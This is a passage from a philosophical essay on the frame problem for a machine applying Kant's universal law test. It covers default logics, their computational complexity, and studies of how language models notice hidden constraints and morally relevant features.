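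Some researchers object to calling this the frame problem. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, describes the philosophers' objections as only superficially related to the original difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very broad reading reduces the frame problem to the problem of formalizing common sense. This is a reasonable complaint about the name, but anyone building a machine for Kant's test still faces the difficulty.

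### An argument from universalization

A robot fetching a teacup can safely assume that nearly everything else in the world stays as it was. A machine that tests a maxim imagines a change in everybody's conduct, which seems to make the relevance problem much worse. The argument runs as follows:

1. A change in everyone's conduct may affect any fact.
2. A default applies only if nothing the machine knows contradicts it.
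3. Therefore, before applying a default to the universal-law world, the machine has to search everything it knows.
4. No machine can do this in a reasonable time.
5. Therefore, no machine can run the universal law test with defaults.

Premise 1 is ambiguous. It could mean that for almost any fact about society, some maxim would change that fact if everyone acted on it, which is probably true. It could also mean that each maxim could change every fact, which does not follow from the first reading. A law of false promising might affect interest rates and the number of new houses, but not the boiling point of water or the year of Kant's birth. A machine with a causal model of the universal-law world recalculates only what depends on the new conduct.

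Still, premise 1 casts doubt on a common shortcut. Many programs update the facts that an action obviously affects and leave the rest unchanged, which McDermott calls the "sleeping dog" strategy. A robot using it may record the teacup's new position but not that the spoon inside has moved too. Usually little goes wrong, because most actions change little. Fodor objects that some actions change a great deal. A world in which all needy borrowers lie would likewise differ from ours in many ways.

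Fodor also doubts that "most facts stay the same" has a clear meaning. He defines a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so switching the fridge off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. A builder can leave fridgeons out of the program, but cannot exclude a property just because it depends on distant events. Lenders care a great deal about whether a promise is made in a mostly honest society, and events far away can change this for every promise at once. The builder therefore has to know something about lenders to tell which properties matter.

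Premise 2 is true of Reiter's logic, where the justification of a default must be consistent with the whole extension, but false of the other systems. To apply a rule containing `not suspected`, an answer set solver has to consider only the rules that could establish `suspected` and whatever those rules depend on. A machine using defeasible logic similarly looks for rules that support the opposite conclusion, so neither system needs to check irrelevant facts such as the bank's opening hours.

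Even Reiter's stricter check misses some exceptions. Suppose the machine's knowledge base records that the bank burned down last night but has no rule connecting fires with lending. Nothing in it is then inconsistent with the bank's making a loan, so the default applies in all three systems. Step 3 therefore depends on the false assumption that a complete search would be enough, besides overstating how much of its knowledge base a machine has to search.

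### How long a search takes

Premise 4 is about computation. Computer scientists have fairly exact results for rules without variables, including Georg Gottlob's on default logic (1992) and Michael Maher's on defeasible logic (2001). These results classify problems by how the time needed to solve them grows in the worst case. In an NP problem, such as deciding whether a set of sentences is consistent, a machine can check a proposed solution quickly but may need very long to find one. NP-complete problems are the hardest of this kind, and every known method for solving them can take exponential time.

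| System | Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Reiter's default logic | Does some extension contain the conclusion? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Reiter's default logic | Do all extensions contain it? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Default logic without "or" | Does some extension contain it? | NP-complete |
| Answer set programs | Does some answer set contain it? | NP-complete |
| Answer set programs | Do all answer sets contain it? | coNP-complete |
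| Answer set programs with no loops through "not" | Does the single answer set contain it? | Time proportional to the program's size |
| Defeasible logic | Can the machine prove it? | Time proportional to the theory's size |

Σ₂ᵖ means, roughly, one hard problem inside another. The machine must find the right combination of defaults, and checking any combination raises further consistency questions that may each be hard. Thirty defaults already give more than a billion combinations, though good solvers avoid trying most of them. Π₂ᵖ and coNP are the counterparts for questions about *all* extensions or answer sets. The row for answer set programs assumes that no rule has "or" in its conclusion. Allowing it makes the problems as hard as those in Reiter's logic.

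The restrictions that make reasoning faster also limit what a builder can express. A machine without "or" cannot store the fact that a bank will demand either collateral or a guarantor. If its rules cannot loop through "not", it cannot leave open whether a lender believes or suspects a borrower, so the builder has to settle the conflict beforehand. Defeasible logic allows conflicts, but no conclusion follows from an unresolved one. If a bank would refuse a loan in each of two conflicting extensions, a skeptical reasoner using Reiter's logic can conclude that it refuses, but this conclusion generally doesn't follow in defeasible logic.

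Variables also add computation, because a solver usually writes out a copy of each rule for every combination of individuals. In a town of 1,000, a rule that mentions three people yields a billion copies. Olson's universal law also doesn't specify who lies to whom. If ten people each lie to one of the other nine, there are about 3.5 billion possibilities. A builder can avoid nearly all of this computation by modeling one typical borrower and one typical lender, but the model then cannot represent a lender with unusual customers.

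Premise 4 is therefore false for a machine with a suitably restricted logic. If it could process ten million rules a second, it would get through a billion in under two minutes. But Dennett observes that people know trillions of things, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, and that nobody could store all of these separately. A machine with comparable knowledge would have to produce most such facts when it needed them, and these results do not explain how it would choose which to produce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that a search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but that it is a mystery how anyone works out that these are the things to look for.

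### Working back from the purpose

On the practical reading, a machine can avoid much of the search through the effects of a law of false promising. It can start from Karli's purpose, list the conditions her promise needs to achieve it, and check whether the law would remove any of them. Her lender must have money, hear the promise and believe it. Under the law, the lender would not believe it, so the machine does not have to work out other effects, such as how many houses people would build.

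Here too, prohibitions are easier to establish than permissions. One failed condition is enough to forbid the maxim, unless something else, such as collateral, would still make the promise effective. To permit the maxim, the machine has to check that none of the conditions fails, and the list of conditions has no clear end. Karli wants to travel, so her money must still have value and someone must still sell tickets. If general lying would ruin the airlines, which sell seats months in advance on trust, her plan fails for a reason unrelated to her lender.

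This is the qualification problem again, and it suggests that a machine should report prohibitions and permissions differently. It can name the condition that fails when it reports a prohibition, but when it reports a permission it can list the conditions it checked and leave the user to think of others.

The method is less useful for contradictions in the will. A man who resolves never to help anyone may someday need help with almost any purpose, so the machine cannot start from the purpose in his maxim. Kant shortens the search by relying on the general fact that people need help instead of predicting what this man will want, but somebody had to recognize that this fact was relevant.

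### Stopping early

McDermott also answers Fodor that people, too, overlook consequences they had all the information to foresee, as novice chess players constantly do. If bounded search is good enough for human judgment, it may be good enough for a machine. Fodor replies that this does not explain where to draw the boundary, since a sensible boundary would include what is relevant and leave out the rest.

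This objection seems right against a theory of how the mind works, but it is weaker against a builder, who can set the boundary by trial and error. The builder could test a thousand maxims with a ten-second search, repeat the test with a ten-minute search and count the verdicts that change. If only three change, the longer search is probably not worth the wait for everyday maxims. The comparison would not reveal facts that both searches missed, but people could look for some of them by reviewing a sample of the verdicts.

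A machine might do more harm than a person even if it overlooks no more. When a person forgets that a plan depends on trust, the mistake usually affects that person and a few others, but a program that a million people consult may repeat it for all of them.

### What language models notice

Language models seem to avoid the search altogether. A model asked whether a bank will lend to Karli may mention collateral without first going through a list of facts about banks. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested models on a version of the frame problem by giving them ten facts about a city, including a broken-down car, a building close to collapse and mimosa in bloom. The models had to choose the facts that mattered for a walk to the library and then plan a route. Several commercial models scored consistently well. However, the prompt supplied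 the candidate facts, and ten are few enough that even Dennett's last robot could have sorted them in time.

The harder task is to think of a fact that nobody has mentioned. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that people discussing the post online connected it with the frame problem.

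Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions with similar traps, such as a plan to pay with a photograph of banknotes. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. Wu and colleagues selected questions that made models fail, so the results don't measure how often models make such errors in everyday use. The models often had the knowledge they needed. One model, GLM-5.1, noticed the problem but went along with the plan anyway in 44% of the questions. When the researchers removed the misleading task and asked again, models that had failed could often state the relevant fact.

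A model can also get the car wash question right without thinking about the car, simply by always recommending driving. To detect this, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp. The edit removes the hidden constraint and reverses the best answer. They measured

selectivity = P(cautious choice | constraint applies) − P(cautious choice | constraint removed)

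where the cautious choice is the one that the constraint would require. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the constraint scores 0.

Ten models from July 2026 scored between 0.41 and 0.88. People scored 0.87, but Li and colleagues had used the same people's answers to select the questions, which inflates the human score. Claude Opus 4.6 made the cautious choice every time the constraint applied, but also in 18% of trials where it did not. A machine applying Kant's test could make the same mistake. If its model always predicted that lenders would not believe the borrower, it would correctly predict that false promises fail in the universal-law world, but wrongly predict that honest ones fail too.

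Li and colleagues tried three alternative prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity. Another prompt told the models to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable, and DeepSeek R1 then applied absent constraints about 31 percentage points more often. Kant's test also involves imagining a changed world, so a builder should probably ask about the actual world in a separate conversation.

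Giving the model more information can also make its reasoning worse. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a short reasoning template led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to mention in all 100 runs that the car must be at the car wash. When the same template was part of two longer prompts, the model did so in none of 20 runs with one and 7 of 20 with the other. Putting every background fact into the prompt may therefore make the model less likely to use the right one.

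### Morally relevant facts

The evidence on *morally* relevant features is similar. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, had people compare answers from six language models with answers from members of the public. On published moral dilemmas, where the important features are easy to see, raters judged four of the models significantly better than the human respondents at identifying those features. On new stories that buried the features among irrelevant details, three models did significantly worse than the humans, and none did significantly better. The study used only 12 stories in each experiment, and the models are now old.

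*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) took 1,000 cases, changed details that should not matter, and gave the cases to eight models. The models often listed a different number of moral features afterwards, but the content of their lists stayed much the same. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), by contrast, rewording a scenario without changing any morally relevant feature had large effects on verdicts. For eight of nine frontier models, the spread between wordings exceeded 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The paper used only three scenarios and presents them as an illustration of its method.

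The two results are compatible, because a model may list the same features every time and still weigh them differently. For Kant's test, this is another reason to ask the model only for facts. But a model can pass a stability test without ever mentioning consent, so a stable list may still be incomplete. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* acknowledges that such tests detect failures more reliably than they confirm success.

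Newer models will probably make fewer of these mistakes. But an answer that leaves out an important fact can read as well as a complete one, so fluency is not evidence that an answer is complete. To check directly, we would need a full list of the relevant facts, which would make asking the model unnecessary.

A builder can at least estimate how many conditions are missing, using the method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one model finds eight conditions that Karli's plan depends on, another finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second model found half of the first model's conditions, so if the models search independently, it probably found about half of all the conditions. That would make about twelve in total. The two models together found ten, so about two are missing. But models that learned from much the same text tend to overlook the same facts, so the true number missing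 is probably higher. Comparing a model's list with one from somebody who has worked in a bank would give a better estimate.

### Do moral principles need exceptions?

In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Horgan and Timmons (2009) argue that the frame problem supports the view that no set of exceptionless general principles fully captures what is right and wrong. They also argue that people do not need such principles to master morality.

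One version of the argument starts from the observation that people are good at noticing what matters in a new situation. Decades of work on the frame problem suggest that they don't do this by following programmable rules. If people learn to judge well without such rules, their success is no reason to think that a complete set of exceptionless moral principles exists. And if anything can be morally relevant in some situation, a principle that mentions only a few features will eventually give the wrong answer in some case.

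This suits particularists such as Dancy. *A Matter of Principle* (Schroeder 2007) describes particularists as criticizing the appeal to principles in the tradition of Kant and Mill. Their opponents, generalists, defend principles.

A generalist can reply that how people recognize right answers is a different question from what makes those answers right. A good chess player sees a strong move without calculating every continuation, yet whether the move wins depends entirely on rules that have no exceptions. Morality could be similar, with principles that hold in every case although nobody consults them. The comparison is imperfect because we already know the rules of chess, but it shows that people's ability to judge well without consulting rules is only weak evidence that no such rules exist.

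Kantians can also reply that the Formula of Universal Law does not list morally relevant features. "Take the fastest route" can be a rule without exceptions even though nobody can list everything that might close a road. Similarly, the formula can hold without exceptions even if the duties it produces are defaults, as in the reply to Bagnoli.

This reply defends the formula better than it defends a machine that applies it. A driver who follows the rule about routes still gets stuck if she hasn't heard that a bridge is closed. Horgan and Timmons could accept such an exceptionless formula and respond that nearly all the difficulty of moral judgment now lies in finding the facts and describing the act. If so, a Kantian can keep the principle but should expect it to resolve little of that difficulty.
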